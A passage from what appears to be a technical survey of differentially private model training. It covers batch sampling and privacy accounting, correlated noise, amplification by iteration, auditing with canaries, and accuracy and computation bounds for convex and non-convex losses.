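When batches are large, setting a maximum batch size wastes little computing capacity and barely increases δ. An expected batch of 65,536 records has a standard deviation of about 256, so a maximum 3% above the average is about eight standard deviations above it. In a single pass over 37 million records at ε = 5, this maximum would add less than 1% to a δ of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. Small batches vary more relative to their size. Romijnders and Koskela (2024), in *Convex Approximation of Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Hidden State Differential Privacy*, calculate that with a maximum of 256 records, ten passes, ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the expected batch must shrink to 166, which wastes 35% of the computing capacity.

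Chua and colleagues trained models to predict clicks on 46 million online ads. At the same σ, private models did about equally well with shuffled and truncated Poisson batches, even though Poisson sampling leaves out about 37% of the records in a single pass. When each sampler used the σ that its own accounting required, Poisson sampling did better at small ε, and shuffling did slightly better at large ε. This second comparison favoured shuffling, because its σ came from a lower bound on the noise it needs. No one had a useful upper bound for this setting, so a valid guarantee required accounting for shuffled batches as if their order were fixed, which for E passes means using the one-step formula with σ/√E.

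Balls-and-bins sampling stays closer to existing software. In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) assign each record independently to one random batch per pass. A trainer can implement this by shuffling the data as usual and cutting the list into batches of random size. Every record still appears once per pass, but knowing which batches hold the other records no longer reveals which batch holds the target. Chua and colleagues prove that this sampler is at least as private as shuffling. Neither balls-and-bins nor Poisson sampling is more private at every ε. In tests on two advertising datasets, balls-and-bins sampling gave models about as accurate as those trained with shuffling at the same σ, with a δ mostly below that of Poisson sampling.

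Chua and colleagues estimate δ by simulating the privacy loss many times, so their upper bound holds only with high confidence, 99.9% in their experiments. Feldman and Shenfeld have since proved bounds that need no simulation for random allocation, which generalises balls-and-bins by putting each record in k randomly chosen steps out of t. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) summarises their result as showing that random allocation is at least as private as Poisson sampling at a rate slightly above k/t, and that the difference vanishes in the limit. The paper studies when the comparison holds at exactly the same rate. It helps that joining one batch makes a record less likely to join another. A sampler that has the same rate but tends to bunch a record's appearances together violates the bound by a factor of 3.4 with only four steps. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling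 based on Random Allocation* (2026) adds upper and lower bounds on the errors of any attacker.

### Noise that partly cancels itself

All of these samplers require control over the order of the data. Someone training a model on data from people's phones often lacks this control, because phones join when they are charging and online. Correlated noise gives useful guarantees without random sampling.

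In plain SGD, the parameters after T steps depend on the running sum of the gradients, so the noise in that sum matters more than the noise in any one step. If the noise is independent at each step, the standard deviation of its sum is √T times that of a single draw, or 31.6 times after 1,000 steps. If the trainer instead draws fresh noise zₜ at each step but adds zₜ − 0.9zₜ₋₁, each step cancels most of the previous draw. The noise in the running sum is then the latest draw plus a tenth of all the earlier ones, and its standard deviation after 1,000 steps is only 3.3 times that of a single draw.

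This cancellation also helps an attacker. If the first output is g₁ + z₁ and the second is g₂ + z₂ − 0.9z₁, adding 0.9 times the first to the second gives g₂ + 0.9g₁ + z₂. The attacker therefore observes g₁ again, scaled by 0.9 and with fresh noise, then scaled by 0.81 from the third output, and so on. Together, these observations reveal as much as a single observation of a gradient √(1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 2.29 times as long. If each record is used once, the trainer must therefore make σ 2.29 times as large. The noise in the running sum is then 7.6 instead of 31.6, with the same ε and δ.

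Matrix factorisation generalises this trick. The T gradients form the rows of a matrix G, and a matrix A turns them into running sums. The trainer factors A into BC, adds independent noise Z to CG, and multiplies by B. The result is AG + BZ, the true running sums plus correlated noise. Since B is applied only after the noise is added, the privacy loss is that of a single Gaussian mechanism applied to CG. For a record used once, the sensitivity is the clipping norm times the largest Euclidean norm of any column of C. The trainer can search for the factors that give the least error. DP-FTRL, which Kairouz and colleagues proposed in 2021, instead used a fixed scheme in which each noise draw covers a block of steps arranged in a binary tree.

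Using a record again in a later pass exposes it further, so the proof requires a limit on how often a record appears and usually on how soon it can return. Romijnders and Koskela also note that correlated noise takes extra memory and computation.

Random sampling can be combined with correlated noise, though the best settings change. *Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2024) found that balls-and-bins sampling beat the available analysis of Poisson sampling for correlated noise at every ε below 16. With independent noise, the two samplers were about equal at small ε, and Poisson sampling was clearly better at large ε. *DP-λCGD* (2026) sets the strength of the correlation with one number, λ, and found that random sampling favours a smaller λ than the one that minimises error in the running sums. This is because cancelling noise between steps helps less when sampling already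 hides the individual steps.

### Releasing only the final model

All the accountants above assume that an attacker sees every noisy gradient. But many trainers publish only the final parameters and delete the rest, in which case the privacy loss might stop growing as training continues.

Feldman, Mironov, Talwar and Thakurta showed in 2018 that, for convex losses, later steps help to hide earlier ones, an effect called privacy amplification by iteration. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step size is small enough, two runs on neighbouring datasets with the same noise never move further apart on a step that uses a shared record, as in the analysis of bolt-on SGD. Each step also adds fresh noise, which makes any gap left by earlier steps harder to detect.

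In 2022, Altschuler and Talwar proved that the privacy loss stops growing if the parameters stay in a set of bounded width W. For a convex, smooth and L-Lipschitz training loss, the Rényi privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of steps up to about nW/(Lη) steps, where n is the number of records and η is the learning rate, and then stays constant. This threshold is roughly the number of steps one record would need to move the parameters across the whole set, if it shifted them by Lη/n per step on average. Two runs on datasets that differ in one record are never more than W apart, and the noise added over the most recent nW/(Lη) steps is enough to hide a gap of that size.

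This point may come very late. In the earlier hospital example, with 100,000 patients, L = 1, parameters of length at most 5 (so W = 10) and a learning rate of 0.1, it comes after about ten million steps, or 100,000 passes over the data with batches of 1,000.

Strong convexity speeds things up, because every step shrinks the old gap. Bok and colleagues proved in 2024 a bound for noisy gradient descent that goes through fixed batches in the same order on every pass. It bounds the total loss by that of one Gaussian step with noise multiplier 1/μ, where

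μ = μ₁ · √(1 + c^(2k−2) · (1 − c²)/(1 − c^k)² · (1 − c^(k(E−1)))/(1 + c^(k(E−1))))

Here μ₁ is the value of μ for a single pass, k is the number of batches per pass, E is the number of passes, and c is the factor by which a step shrinks the gap, usually 1 − ηλ. As E grows, the last fraction approaches 1 and μ levels off.

Romijnders and Koskela consider 60,000 records, batches of 1,000 and σ = 15. With ηλ = 10⁻⁴, δ = 10⁻⁵ and the replace-one definition, the formula gives ε = 1.2 after 400 passes and at most 1.3 however many passes are made. If the attacker saw every step of the same run, ε would be about 14. The formula's result is slightly better than Poisson sampling achieves with the same noise, and the method needs no random batches. But the regulariser has to be strong enough, and it affected accuracy a little at this ηλ and considerably at twice the value.

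To use the bound beyond logistic regression, Romijnders and Koskela trained a strongly convex approximation of a small neural network with one hidden layer. On standard image classification tasks, the approximation matched the accuracy of the original type of network trained with DP-SGD at a similar privacy level. The approach does not extend to deep networks.

Without convexity, hiding the intermediate steps does not generally improve the privacy bound. Annamalai proved in 2024 that for some non-convex losses, the last parameters from DP-SGD with Poisson sampling reveal as much as the full sequence of noisy gradients. This worst-case result leaves room for better bounds under extra assumptions, and Chien and Li proved one the same year for training confined to a bounded set and losses whose gradients change by a limited amount between nearby parameters. Trainers usually cannot verify these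 assumptions with useful constants for an ordinary deep network, so they have to count every step even if they release only the final model.

### How small the noise can be

A privacy accountant computes ε from σ. Ertan and van Dijk instead show that one pass over shuffled data in M steps needs σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) for meaningful privacy, whichever accountant is used.

They measure privacy by an attacker's two error rates. Random guessing has false positive and false negative rates that add up to 1. If the best attack brings the sum down to s, the separation from perfect privacy is κ = (1 − s)/√2, which lies between 0 and 0.71. For any σ below the threshold, they prove that

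κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

The proof uses an attacker who, as before, subtracts the known gradients and takes one reading per step. If the target is present, it raises one of the M readings by 1/σ standard deviations. The largest of M pure noise readings is typically just below √(2 ln M) standard deviations, so the target's reading tends to stand out if 1/σ is larger than √(2 ln M). The attacker reports the target as present whenever any reading exceeds 1/σ. With 390 steps and σ just below the threshold of 0.29, this attack detects the target at least half the time, with false alarms in at most 12% of cases. The same threshold applies to Poisson sampling, but the bound on κ is multiplied by 0.63 because the target is in none of the batches 37% of the time.

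Meeting the threshold is far from enough for privacy. Ertan and van Dijk trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 with σ exactly at the threshold. With batches of 128, σ was 0.29, and accuracy after ten passes was 40.4%, compared with 80.1% without privacy. Yet ε was at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 103.7 after ten. They interpret this as a fundamental conflict between privacy and accuracy.

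Their own results for other batch sizes make the conflict look less fundamental. The theorem limits σ, but the noise in the averaged gradient depends on σ divided by the batch size. The table gives accuracies after ten passes with shuffled batches.

| Batch size | σ at the threshold | σ / batch size | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with noise | ε at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 0.0023 | 80.1% | 40.4% | 103.7 |
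| 512 | 0.33 | 0.00064 | 70.5% | 59.8% | 84.2 |
| 1,024 | 0.36 | 0.00035 | 60.4% | 56.7% | 74.0 |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 0.00011 | 45.9% | 38.3% | 53.0 |

Increasing the batch size from 128 to 1,024 images raises σ by a quarter but cuts the noise in the average by a factor of more than six, and the accuracy lost to noise shrinks from 40 points to 4. Larger batches also mean fewer steps in ten passes, which is why accuracy without privacy falls as batches grow. With 25 passes, batches of 1,024 reached 67.0% with noise, against 43.4% for batches of 128. The accuracy lost to noise grows again at 4,096, so the noise-to-batch ratio doesn't fully explain the loss.

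The experiment also overstates the damage from the noise. Ertan and van Dijk chose all the training settings except the clipping norm for runs without noise, then kept them when they added noise, although noisy training often needs a different learning rate. Some of the results seem to come from unstable training rather than a limit on what the model can learn. For example, a text classifier with 136 million parameters, trained with noise in batches of 256, was 76.1% accurate after one pass through the data, 27.1% after ten and 76.3% after 25, each in a separate run.

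Despite the theorem, a trainer with more data can reduce the noise by using larger batches. Ertan and van Dijk point out that at a batch size of 256, going from 1.3 million images to 5.8 billion lowers the threshold only from 0.24 to 0.17. But with a hundred times the data and batches a hundred times as large, M and the threshold stay the same, while the noise in each averaged gradient falls a hundredfold. Large private runs work this way, including VaultGemma, which used about half a million sequences per batch.

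### Bounding ε from below by attack

An accountant's ε is an upper bound that rests on a proof and on code that does what the proof assumes. An audit attacks trained models to bound ε from below. The auditor picks a target record, often an unusual one called a canary, and trains many models with it and many without it. An attack then guesses which models saw the target. By the definition of differential privacy, any attack satisfies

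ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − false negative rate) / false positive rate)

If an attack detects the target in 20% of the models trained on it and falsely detects it in 1% of the others, then ε is at least ln 20, or about 3, when δ is negligible. A claimed ε of 1 would be wrong, whether because of a mistake in the proof, a bug in the clipping code or a sampler that does not match the accounting. According to Chua and colleagues, audits of shuffled DP-SGD have found more leakage than Poisson accounting allows.

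An audit that finds a small ε doesn't prove that the true ε is small, because a better attack might find a larger one. The number of models also limits how large an ε the audit can show. If an attack makes no mistakes on 1,000 models trained with the target example and 1,000 trained without it, we can conclude, at 95% confidence for each rate, only that both error rates are below 0.3%. The audit can then show only that ε is at least 5.8, even if the true value is 100.

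Some defences are designed to lower the audited ε directly. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) planted a blank image as a canary among handwritten digits and compared audits with and without its defence. The defence worked with both Poisson and shuffled batches. A lower audited ε shows that this attack does worse on this canary, but a proof is needed to show that the protection holds for other attacks and other records.

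## How much accuracy privacy costs when the loss is convex

For convex losses, researchers know almost exactly how the accuracy lost to privacy depends on the number of training examples, n, and the number of parameters. The best algorithms have an excess risk provably close to the lowest any private algorithm can achieve. In 2014, Bassily and colleagues gave matching upper and lower bounds that also cover losses with kinks, for which the best earlier guarantees on excess risk were about √n times as large.

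Their bounds assume that each record's loss is convex with a slope of at most 1, and that the parameters lie in a convex set of diameter 1, so the excess average loss is at most 1. For other problems, the convex bounds scale with the maximum slope times the diameter. The hospital in the earlier sections limited its parameters to a length of 5, so its set has a diameter of 10 and its bounds are ten times as large.

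The table gives the lowest achievable excess empirical risk, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The example has n = 100,000 records, d = 1,000 parameters and ε = 1. Bassily and colleagues minimise the summed loss, so the figures in their paper are n times as large.

| Loss | (ε, δ) | Example | Pure ε | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | √d/(nε) | 0.0003 | d/(nε) | 0.01 |
| Strongly convex | d/(n²ε²) | 0.0000001 | d²/(n²ε²) | 0.0001 |

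For comparison, the error from having only a random sample of the population is about 1/√n, or 0.003. The second row assumes a strong convexity constant λ of about 1, and the algorithms' guarantees get worse in proportion to 1/λ.

### How noisy gradient descent reaches the (ε, δ) rate

Suppose a trainer computes the average gradient over all records at each of T steps and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each coordinate. The trainer then takes a step of size η, returns to the nearest allowed point if the step left the set, and finally publishes the average of the parameters over all steps. A standard result bounds the expected excess loss by

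1/(2ηT) + (η/2)(1 + ds²)

The first term is large if the steps are too few or too short to reach the minimum, and the second is large if the steps are so long that noise makes the parameters fluctuate widely. The best step size makes the two terms equal, and their sum is then √((1 + ds²)/T).

Without noise, this is 1/√T, which the trainer can make as small as desired. With privacy, more steps require more noise at each step. As the previous section showed, s must grow with √T, so s = c√T/(nε) for some c that depends mainly on δ. The bound becomes

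√(1/T + c²d/(n²ε²))

Extra steps reduce only the first term, so the bound never falls below c√d/(nε). The two terms are equal after n²ε²/(c²d) steps, and taking many more does little to improve the bound.

Under the replace-one definition with δ = 10⁻⁶, the exact formula for Gaussian noise gives a constant of c = 8.4 in the example. This raises the best guaranteed excess loss from 0.0003 to 0.0027, which is nearly as large as the sampling error. Reaching the balance point takes about 140,000 steps, or 14 billion single-record gradients, compared with 10 billion for Bassily and colleagues' single-record version.

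For strongly convex losses, the step size at step t is proportional to 1/(λt). The excess loss is then about (1 + ds²)/(λT), up to a logarithmic factor. Substituting the same s gives a floor of c²d/(λn²ε²), the rate in the second row of the table.

### Why no private algorithm can do much better

The lower bounds come from the difficulty of estimating a mean privately. Let each record be a vector z with coordinates ±1/√d, and let its loss be −θᵀz, where θ has length at most 1. The average loss is smallest at θ*, the unit vector in the direction of the mean record. If the mean has length m, any other θ has an excess loss of at least (m/2)‖θ − θ*‖².

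For every (ε, δ)-private algorithm with δ well below 1/n, some dataset has a mean of length m, about √d/(nε), that the algorithm estimates with error of order m. On such a dataset, a private optimiser cannot reliably return a point close to θ*, because multiplying that point by m would estimate the mean more accurately than this bound allows. Its excess loss is therefore of order m, or √d/(nε).

For pure privacy, a counting argument shows why the limit is d/(nε):

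1. Construct a collection of datasets whose number grows exponentially with d. Any two differ in at most k records, and their means are about k/n apart.
2. An accurate algorithm gives a different answer for each dataset at least half the time.
3. Changing k records changes any probability by a factor of at most e^(εk). On any one dataset, the algorithm must therefore also give each of the other answers with probability at least e^(−εk)/2.
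4. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so k must be at least of order d/ε. If k is smaller, the algorithm cannot tell the datasets apart, and its error is of order k/n.

The argument fails for (ε, δ)-privacy because even a small δ can exceed the tiny probabilities in step 3. The proof for that case uses fingerprinting codes, which are datasets built so that any accurate estimate of the mean reveals at least one record.

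The loss in this construction is linear, so smoothness alone cannot reduce the accuracy lost to privacy. For strongly convex losses, Bassily and colleagues use ½‖θ − z‖². The excess loss is then half the squared error in the mean, so the second row of the table contains the squares of the entries in the first.

### Why pure privacy needs another algorithm

Noisy gradient descent with Laplace noise satisfies pure privacy but doesn't achieve the best rate. When δ = 0, the trainer has to add up the ε of every step, so the noise at each step grows with T rather than √T. The length of the noise vector also grows with d rather than √d. The bound on the excess loss becomes roughly √(1/T + d²T/(n²ε²)). It is smallest after about nε/d steps, where it is roughly √(d/(nε)), and further steps increase it. In the example, training should stop after 100 steps with an error of 0.1, ten times the optimum.

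Bassily and colleagues use the exponential mechanism to draw the whole parameter vector at once rather than in steps, with density proportional to exp(−εn·L(θ; D)/2). Replacing a record changes the summed loss n·L by a function with a slope of at most 2, so this function varies by at most 2 over a set of diameter 1. Normalising the density cancels any constant shift, so the density changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

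Parameters with a higher loss are individually less likely, but there are more of them, and the accuracy depends on the balance between these two effects. If the average loss is ‖θ‖, the volume at distance r from the minimum grows like r^(d−1) while the density falls like e^(−εnr/2). The typical distance is then 2d/(nε), or 0.02 in the example. Bassily and colleagues use convexity to show that the volume cannot grow much faster than this for any other loss.

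Drawing the sample is the hard part, because standard samplers only approximate the right distribution and have a small probability of failure, which makes δ non-zero. Bassily and colleagues enclose the parameter set in a cube, penalise points outside the set, and run a random walk on a fine grid until every probability is correct to within a small factor. The running time is polynomial but includes a term of order d³n⁴ε, which is 10²⁹ in the example.

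Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a much faster method in *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing*. They run ordinary DP-SGD with an extremely small δ, replace the result with a random point with probability 1/n², and add a little Laplace noise. This works because, once the random points are mixed in, an event of probability δ can move the output by only about δ^(1/d), and the Laplace noise hides a movement of that size.

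In d dimensions, δ^(1/d) is small only if δ is extremely small. The formula gives a δ of about 10^(−14,214) for the example. DP-SGD can use such a small δ because its error depends on √(d·ln(1/δ)). Here ln(1/δ) is roughly d times a logarithm, so the error becomes d/(nε) times a logarithmic factor, which is nearly 6 in the example. The method needs about n²ε^(3/2)/d gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithms, or about ten million in the example. Its final guarantee is 2ε, so the trainer has to start with half the intended ε.

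### Localisation for strongly convex losses

Exponential sampling over the whole parameter set does not take advantage of strong convexity. Bassily and colleagues therefore use a method they call localisation, which uses half of ε to find a small region that contains the minimum and the other half to search inside it.

The first stage uses output perturbation to find a point within about d/(λnε) of the true minimiser. The second runs exponential sampling in a ball of about that radius around the point. Exponential sampling has an error of about d/(nε) times the diameter of the set, so the final error is about d²/(λn²ε²), which matches the best rate when λ is constant.

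In the example with λ = 1, the first-stage noise averages 0.04 in length and almost never exceeds 0.05. The second stage can therefore search a ball of diameter 0.1, and its expected excess loss is at most about 0.004. Either method alone, using all of ε, would guarantee only a bound of 0.02. Noisy gradient descent does not need localisation for (ε, δ)-privacy, because its shrinking step sizes already exploit strong convexity.

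### From the training data to new data

A trainer usually cares about the loss on new data. One way to bound it is to show that the training loss is close to the population loss for every possible θ at once. For some losses, the largest gap between the two is of order √(d/n), or 0.1 in the example, which would be much larger than all the other errors. The 2014 paper used other arguments to get a bound of about d^(1/4)/√n, or 0.018, when ε is 1.

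In 2019, Bassily and colleagues proved that the best possible excess population risk is

1/√n + √d/(nε)

up to logarithmic factors. In the example, this is 0.0032 + 0.0003. Their proof relies on stability. If replacing one training record changes the expected loss on any other record by at most a, the loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most a on average. For smooth losses, noisy SGD has a = ηT/n, which adds a third term to the earlier bound:

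1/(2ηT) + (η/2)(1 + ds²) + ηT/n

Too many steps now also cause overfitting. With about n steps of size 1/√n, every term is of order 1/√n, provided d is at most about nε².

Under the same condition, privacy is asymptotically free, meaning that the private and non-private errors shrink at the same rate as n grows. With 100,000 records, d can be as large as 100,000 at ε = 1 but only 1,000 at ε = 0.1. For pure privacy the limit is ε√n, or 316 parameters at ε = 1. Privacy can still add substantial error even when the rates match. With the constant c = 8.4 from above, the guaranteed error from privacy in the example is close to the sampling error. On the training data, privacy is never free, because a non-private solver can bring the excess empirical risk down to zero.

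All these results assume a bounded slope. Linear regression with squared error violates this if the features can be arbitrarily large. Lowy (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, assumes instead that the average of the k-th power of the gradient's length is bounded, for some k of at least 2. If that bound and the diameter are both 1, the best excess population risk under pure privacy is about

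1/√n + (d/(nε))^(1−1/k)

In the example, the privacy term is 0.1 for k = 2 and 0.03 for k = 4, and it approaches 0.01 as k grows.

Clipping gradients does not achieve this rate, because noisy gradient steps are inefficient under pure privacy. Lowy instead replaces each loss f(θ), before minimising it, with the smallest value of f(y) + C‖θ − y‖ over all allowed y. The new loss is still convex, and its slope never exceeds C. For example, the squared error becomes linear wherever its slope would exceed C.

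This change shifts the minimum, and the shift can be larger when the search covers a wider set. Lowy therefore narrows the search in rounds, using output perturbation to find a smaller ball each time. If the ball's radius is M times the target, one round reduces M to about M^(1/(k+1)). With k = 2, and ignoring constants, a radius of a million times the target falls to 100 times, then about 5 times, then about 1.7 times. The algorithm runs in polynomial time with high probability.

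### How much computation the best accuracy takes

The 2019 algorithm for smooth losses needed up to n^1.5 gradient evaluations. Feldman, Koren and Talwar (2020), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reached the same accuracy with n, as many as one pass of ordinary SGD. Both of their algorithms use each record only once.

One algorithm relies on privacy amplification by iteration, in which noise added at later steps helps protect the records used earlier. The last records get little of this protection, so the trainer puts them in larger batches, where each record has less influence on the step. The guarantee covers only the final parameters, and publishing the average of the parameters over all steps could reveal far more.

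The other algorithm is a form of localisation. Each phase runs ordinary SGD on a fresh part of the data and adds Gaussian noise to the result. Each phase roughly halves the distance to the minimum, and the noise only has to be small compared with the current distance, so earlier phases can add more. A similar algorithm achieves a rate of 1/n + d/(n²ε²) for strongly convex losses in nearly linear time.

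Both need the loss to have a smoothness constant below about min(√n, εn/√d), which is 316 in the example. Logistic loss qualifies, with a constant of 1/4, but losses with kinks do not, and private training for them has been much slower. Asi, Feldman and colleagues (2021) reduced the number of gradient evaluations from n² to n^1.5 in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, a different paper with the same main title. The table compares the algorithms, ignoring constants and logarithms.

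| Loss | Source | Gradient evaluations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| With kinks | Bassily and colleagues, 2019 | n^4.5 | 3 × 10²² |
| With kinks | Feldman and colleagues | n² | 10 billion |
| With kinks | Asi and colleagues | n^1.5 | 32 million |
| Smooth | Bassily and colleagues, 2019 | n^1.5 | 32 million |
| Smooth | Feldman and colleagues | n | 100,000 |

Faster methods exist for some kinked losses. For generalised linear models such as the support vector machine, *Differentially Private Stochastic Optimization* (2021) smooths the loss and then applies a linear-time algorithm, taking about n log n time in total. For general losses with d below nε², *On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles* (Menart and Nikolov, 2025) cites a 2023 method that needs about n + (nd)^(2/3)/ε evaluations. That is roughly 300,000 in the example.

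Menart and Nikolov also prove that privacy can make training slower. They consider methods like DP-SGD, in which the optimiser sees only a private summary of each batch of gradients. For losses with kinks and d above about 1/α², reaching an excess loss of α takes at least about

min(√d/α², d/ln(1/α))

gradient evaluations. Without privacy, 1/α² are enough. With a million parameters and α = 0.1, this is 100,000 evaluations instead of 100, ignoring constants.

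The proof uses a loss with about 1/α² hidden directions, and the optimiser has to find all of them. Describing one direction takes about d units of information. If k gradients in a batch reveal the same direction, a private summary of the batch leaks at most roughly k² units about that direction. The optimiser therefore needs about √d gradients for each direction, even if it collects them all in one batch.

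Small batches are less efficient because the leak grows with the square of k. With batches of m, DP-SGD needs at least about (√d + d/m)/α² evaluations, unless it makes a very large number of steps. In the same example, this bound is about 200,000 for batches of 1,000 and 1.1 million for batches of 100. In non-private training, by contrast, large batches waste computation.

For smooth losses, Menart and Nikolov prove that every private algorithm, whether or not it works with private summaries, needs at least about √d/α + min(1/α², n) evaluations, up to logarithms. With 1,000 parameters and α = 0.003, the first term is about 10,000 and the second about 100,000, so privacy adds little. With a million parameters and α = 0.01, the first term is 100,000 and the second 10,000. Neither term depends on ε. A smaller ε raises the lowest achievable error but does not make a given achievable error slower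 to reach.

### When the number of parameters stops mattering

The factor √d describes the worst case, and some common problems avoid it. Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, study generalised linear models whose parameters can take any value. Their error bound replaces √d/(nε) with √r/(nε), where r is the rank of the feature matrix (the number of independent directions in the records' features). It also uses the distance between the starting point and the minimiser in place of the diameter of the parameter set.

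Suppose 100,000 records have a million features each but vary in only 100 independent directions. The bound then falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, ignoring constants. The trainer does not need to know these directions. Every gradient is a multiple of some record's feature vector. DP-SGD adds a great deal of noise perpendicular to all the feature vectors, but this noise does no harm because it never changes a prediction on the training data.

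Perpendicular noise can do harm if the parameters have to stay in a bounded set, because it makes θ longer, and projecting θ back onto a ball shrinks the whole vector, including the useful part. *The Power of Sampling* (2021) identifies this projection as the obstacle to extending the result to constrained problems. The lower bound of √d/(nε) does not contradict Song and colleagues' result, because the bound uses a linear loss, which has no minimum when θ is unrestricted.

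Song and colleagues prove that √r/(nε) is the best possible rate by applying the mean-estimation argument to the loss |xᵀθ − y|. But a higher rank r does not always make the problem harder. The lower-bound construction in *Differentially Private Generalized Linear Models Revisited* (2022) uses at most about 48nε directions, and adding records with tiny features can raise the rank further without increasing the bound.

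The shape of the parameter set can also help. The lasso and similar methods limit the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which favours models with few non-zero parameters. Under this constraint, Asi and colleagues achieve an excess population risk of about √(ln d/n) + (ln d/(nε))^(2/3) in a single pass for sufficiently smooth losses. In the example, going from a thousand to a million parameters raises the privacy term only from 0.0017 to 0.0027. If the loss has kinks, the √d/(nε) term returns.

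Exact low rank is rare outside linear models, but gradients often lie mostly in a few directions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, assume that the part of the average gradient outside its k most important directions has a length of at most k^(−p), for some p above 1/2. DP-SGD with a suitable regulariser then has an excess empirical risk of about

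(1/(nε))^(2p/(1+2p))

for any number of parameters. With p = 1 and the example's n and ε, this is 0.0005, even for a model with a billion parameters. The worst-case rate for that model would be 0.3.

Li and colleagues found this kind of concentration when they fine-tuned language models, with a few directions accounting for most of the gradients. They suggest this may explain why large models can do well under private fine-tuning despite the worst-case bounds. The theorem does not cover those models because it requires a convex loss.

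## What can be guaranteed when the loss is not convex

DP-SGD protects the training data whatever the shape of the loss, but the accuracy bounds in the previous section assume convexity. For a general non-convex loss, finding the global minimum is NP-hard even without privacy, so researchers do not expect any algorithm to do it in reasonable time for every such loss. Most theorems therefore promise something weaker, a point θ where the loss is nearly flat. Such a point is α-stationary if

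‖∇L(θ; D)‖ ≤ α

and the aim is to make α as small as possible for given n, d and ε.

### What a small gradient leaves open

A guarantee that the gradient is small does not ensure that the loss is close to its minimum. A point with zero gradient may be the global minimum, but it may also be a higher local minimum, a maximum, a saddle point or part of a plateau. The two-valley function θ⁴ − 2θ² + 0.3θ from the first section has three points with zero gradient, all of which satisfy the guarantee. The loss is −1.31 in the deeper valley, −0.71 in the shallower one and 0.01 on the hump between them.

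Plateaus are just as troublesome, because the slope can be small even where the loss is far above its minimum. The loss θ²/(1 + θ²) has its minimum of 0 at θ = 0 and approaches 1 as |θ| grows. At θ = 10 the loss is 0.99, but its slope is only 0.002.

When the loss is convex and the parameters lie in a bounded set, a small gradient guarantees a loss close to the minimum, because the gap is at most the gradient's length times the distance to the minimiser. Without convexity, a bound on the gradient does not bound this gap unless the trainer knows more about the shape of the loss.

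### The basic rate for noisy gradient descent

Suppose each record's loss has a slope of at most 1 and is M-smooth, and training starts at a loss F above the minimum. The trainer runs noisy gradient descent as in the previous section, with T steps of size η ≤ 1/M and noise of standard deviation s in each coordinate. Smoothness then gives

expected loss after the step ≤ current loss − (η/2)‖∇L‖² + (M/2)η²ds²

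The gradient lowers the loss and the noise raises it. Over the whole run the loss cannot fall by more than F, so adding up the steps bounds the average squared gradient by

2F/(ηT) + Mηds²

As before, privacy requires s = c√T/(nε), which turns the bound into

2F/(ηT) + M(ηT) · c²d/(n²ε²)

Both terms depend only on the product ηT, so taking more but smaller steps does not help. At the best value of ηT, the average squared gradient is of order √d/(nε), and the gradient's length is therefore of order

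(√d/(nε))^(1/2)

In the convex case, a sum of the same form bounds the loss gap, but here it bounds only the square of the gradient's length. Bounding the length itself means taking the square root, which turns 0.0003 into 0.018 when n = 100,000, d = 1,000 and ε = 1. With the constants included (M = F = 1 and c = 8.4, as in the previous section), the bound is 0.087 after about 530 steps.

The bound applies to the average over all steps, so the trainer publishes the parameters from a randomly chosen step. Finding the point with the smallest gradient would require measuring gradients on the private data again. *Improved Rates of Differentially Private Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) achieves the same rate with about nε/√d steps on a harder problem, in which the loss at each θ is itself the result of a maximisation.

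### Tracking differences between gradients

Noisy gradient descent adds the same amount of noise at every step, even when the parameters have barely moved and the new gradient is almost the same as the old one. SPIDER, a non-private method from 2018, computes a fresh gradient only occasionally. In between, it keeps a running estimate and adds the change in the gradient since the last step:

new estimate = old estimate + [∇L(θₜ; D) − ∇L(θₜ₋₁; D)]

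Arora, Bassily and colleagues noticed in *Faster Rates of Convergence to Stationary Points in Differentially Private Optimization* (2022) that this change in the gradient is much less sensitive than the gradient itself. Replacing one record can move the average gradient by up to 2/n. But if the parameters moved by a distance r, each record's gradient changed by at most Mr, so replacing a record can move the average change by at most 2Mr/n. With M = 1 and a step of length 0.01, the change needs a hundredth of the noise that the gradient needs.

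The noise in the running estimate builds up, so the trainer has to refresh it every q steps. Leaving out constants, the improved rate follows in three steps:

1. The noise in each change is proportional to the length of the step, and so to the gradient. It stays smaller than the gradient for about q = n²ε²/(dT) steps.
2. The run therefore needs only T/q fresh gradients. Sharing the privacy budget among so few gives each a squared error of about d(T/q)/(n²ε²), which equals (dT/(n²ε²))².
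3. The average squared gradient is then about 1/T + (dT/(n²ε²))². It is smallest after (n²ε²/d)^(2/3) steps.

The resulting gradient has length (√d/(nε))^(2/3), or about 0.005 in the example. The trainer takes about 46,000 steps and refreshes the estimate every 215 steps, whereas the basic method should stop after about 3,000. With random batches, the run needs about 22 million single-record gradients.

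These figures of 0.018 and 0.005 measure slope, so they cannot be compared directly with the loss gap of 0.0003 for convex losses.

Arora and colleagues also argue informally that methods of this kind cannot do better. Any method that uses only noisy gradients and noisy changes in them has some unavoidable error in each, and a known limit on non-private optimisation with such errors gives the same exponent, 2/3. However, they note that this limit relies on losses with about 1/α⁴ parameters. For α = 0.005 that is more than a billion, so the argument does not rule out a better method for the example with 1,000 parameters.

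### Stationary points on new data

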